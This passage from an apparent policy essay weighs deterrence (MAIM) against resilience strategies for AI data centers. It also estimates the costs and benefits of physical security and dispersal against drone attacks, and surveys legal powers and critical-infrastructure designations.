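MAIM is unusual among proposals in that concentrating chips at one site benefits everyone except the site's owner. A gigawatt campus is easy to find, and one team of inspectors could cover it, while a hundred small sites would need many teams and leave more room for cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways of verifying chip locations, and both are simpler when the chips are in a few known places.

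In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the MAIM paper suggested that states that value the stability of mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralized even when they no longer need to. Abecassis would instead use concentration by moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing in data centers. Satellites can detect a building site much more easily than spies can detect a dangerous model. But such a rule would forbid the sites that companies are now building and prevent any good that models trained there might do.

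The same concentration means one attack can do the owner more damage, but a single campus is also cheaper to defend. Emirati planners face this trade-off.

A rival that believed in MAIM might also see dispersal as preparation for a bid for dominance, because it makes sabotage harder. Microsoft and the UAE have ordinary reasons for spreading out their sites, but either decision could be misread this way. MAIM's advice against hardening has a similar problem, because sites may need protection from other attackers. A government could hardly ask Abu Dhabi to leave its data centers exposed to Iranian attack in order to reassure Beijing.

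Partial protection could even be worse for stability than none. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also lets criminals and terrorists steal models, and preventing that is another goal of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

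### Resilience in place of threats

RAND researchers have since proposed two alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out the transition to advanced AI, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is neutral on slowing AI down and isn't a plan for winning the race.

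Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also invest in intelligence about other countries' AI, keep up its own AI development and, most importantly, make the country hard to hurt. For AI sites, that means hiding and dispersing some, hardening others, defending them actively and building in redundancy. He admits that the promises alone would mean little because the two governments trust each other so little.

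His central objection to MAIM is historical. Nuclear peace held because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither had a reason to try. MAIM deliberately keeps AI projects vulnerable, which he thinks reverses the logic it borrows. This is a good argument, though his own use of the analogy is also imperfect. A submarine that survives a first strike can fire back, whereas a data center that survives can only keep computing. Its survival preserves a country's ability to keep up, which deters an attack only if the attacker's aim was to make that country fall behind.

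Hendrycks and Khoja think that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic. That may be true of a secret military program in a mountain, but it is hard to see why a commercial cloud company with spare capacity in several states would cause panic. A careful owner would want most of what Mazarr recommends for data centers anyway, to get through storms and power failures. This resilience is useful whichever side is right about superintelligence, so it is the safer recommendation.

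### The cost argument for protection

The case for protection can also be made without assuming superintelligence. In *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, a commentary for Fortune, the investor Todd Stein (2026) argues that companies built large refineries, power plants and data centers because size made each unit of output cheaper. Now that a drone often costs under $50,000, he argues, those savings come with a risk that nobody priced. He wants companies to compare "risk-adjusted costs", which include the shutdowns and repairs that an attack might cause, and to consider spreading capacity over several smaller sites.

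The imbalance he describes is real. An idle day at Abilene wastes about $17 million, the price of 340 such drones. But whether protection is worth buying depends on how likely an attack is and how much of the loss the protection would prevent, not on the price of the weapon. Cheap drones matter because more people could attempt an attack with them.

Owners currently spend little. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell protective equipment, reports that physical security gets 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and sometimes less than 1% at major companies building at scale. Suppose that the owners of a campus like Abilene raised their spending from 1% to 5% of the $9.9 billion that its land, buildings and utility works probably cost. They would pay about $400 million more, or $20 million a year over 20 years. The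 investment breaks even when:

reduction in yearly risk = $20 million ÷ loss prevented

To pay for itself, the extra spending would have to cut the yearly risk of one $3.9 billion building being destroyed by about 0.5 percentage points, or the yearly risk of a month-long shutdown of the whole campus, which would cost about $510 million, by almost 4 points.

The historical risk is far lower than that. According to the trade magazine Mission Critical, only five cases of sabotage or equipment theft at data centers were reported between 2006 and 2016. If there were just 1,000 data centers then, the yearly rate was about 0.05% per site, and theft is much less costly than losing a building. Companies don't report every incident, and a famous gigawatt campus is a more tempting target than an ordinary server hall, so the true risk for Abilene must be higher. It would have to be at least ten times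 higher for the spending to pay for itself by preventing attacks alone. But better fences and doors also stop thieves and spies, and each rack of AI chips is worth millions of dollars.

Stein's preferred remedy, dispersal, is harder to justify on cost. If splitting a gigawatt campus into four distant sites added a fifth to the cost of land, buildings and utilities, the same guess as for the UAE, the owner would pay about $2.4 billion more. An attack that idled the undivided campus for three months would waste about $1.9 billion, compared with about $0.5 billion if it hit one of the four sites. The split would therefore not pay off until the second such attack. This estimate leaves out lost customers and delayed models, which could change the answer for a company that depends on one site. It also assumes that the attacker strikes only once. For an American owner without such a dependence,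 Stein's argument supports buying spare transformers and keeping backup capacity better than it supports breaking up a campus.

The strike destroyed MiroHost's Kyiv data center while its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved backup computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The same approach would work for serving an AI developer's users, though at a much higher price.

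### Attacks in the United States

Stein's two American examples both concern electrical substations. In 2022 gunfire at two of them in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers for several days, and in 2024 the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who had planned to attack one with a drone. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing on threats to American data centers, takes its example of a physical attack from the Gulf, and Police1 takes its example from Russia. Both infer a possible danger to American sites from attacks abroad. The substation cases are relevant because an AI factory that relies on the grid would stop if its substation failed.

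Data centers have long prepared for attackers on the ground. Jones lists blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, fences, vehicle barriers and cameras, and some sites now use patrol drones and wheeled robots. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards concern who can get into the building. Very few of these measures would help against an attack from above. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, suggested putting protective screens around outdoor equipment and netting overhead, which cost little compared with the chips inside.

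### Who may stop a drone

An owner who detects a hostile drone can usually do little to stop it. Aviation law generally forbids jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission, as Stokel-Walker reports. In the United States, a 2018 law let the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice disable drones that threaten certain facilities, and in December 2025 Congress extended similar powers to trained state and local police. Private companies don't have these powers, but they can install radar and cameras, call for help and shelter their staff.

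Help will probably come from the local police. In a Police1 opinion piece, a writer with decades in policing and national security asks whether anyone building a data center has met with the police chief or sheriff. Officers may arrive without knowing what the building does, who can let them in or which hospitals and banks depend on it. The writer wants the police to take part in emergency planning and the industry to help pay for training and preparation. This modest proposal would also be useful in a fire, and it is probably the easiest to adopt of those discussed here.

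Governments have begun to treat data centers as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, but the consequences of that label vary from place to place.

| Place | Status |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data centers have been critical national infrastructure since September 2024 |
| European Union | A 2022 directive on critical entities includes data center providers but leaves most of their security duties to a separate cybersecurity directive |
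| United States | The 16 critical infrastructure sectors confirmed in April 2024 include information technology and communications, but data centers are not a sector of their own |
| India | Data centers that host sensitive work count as critical infrastructure |

The Indian entry comes from *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026), which points out that a legal designation can't protect a server farm from a long-range drone. It can, however, determine which agency plans for an attack, who receives intelligence warnings and who gets help first.

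The growing federal requirements for American data centers that WilmerHale describes mostly concern foreign influence. They cover foreign investment, access to sensitive data and the export of advanced chips, and none of them requires walls, nets or spare transformers. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rajic (2026) argues that policymakers need to consider protecting the physical infrastructure as data centers expand. One way would be to set a minimum standard of protection for the largest campuses. Owners may calculate that the spending isn't justified, but their calculations leave out the losses of everyone else who depends on the site.
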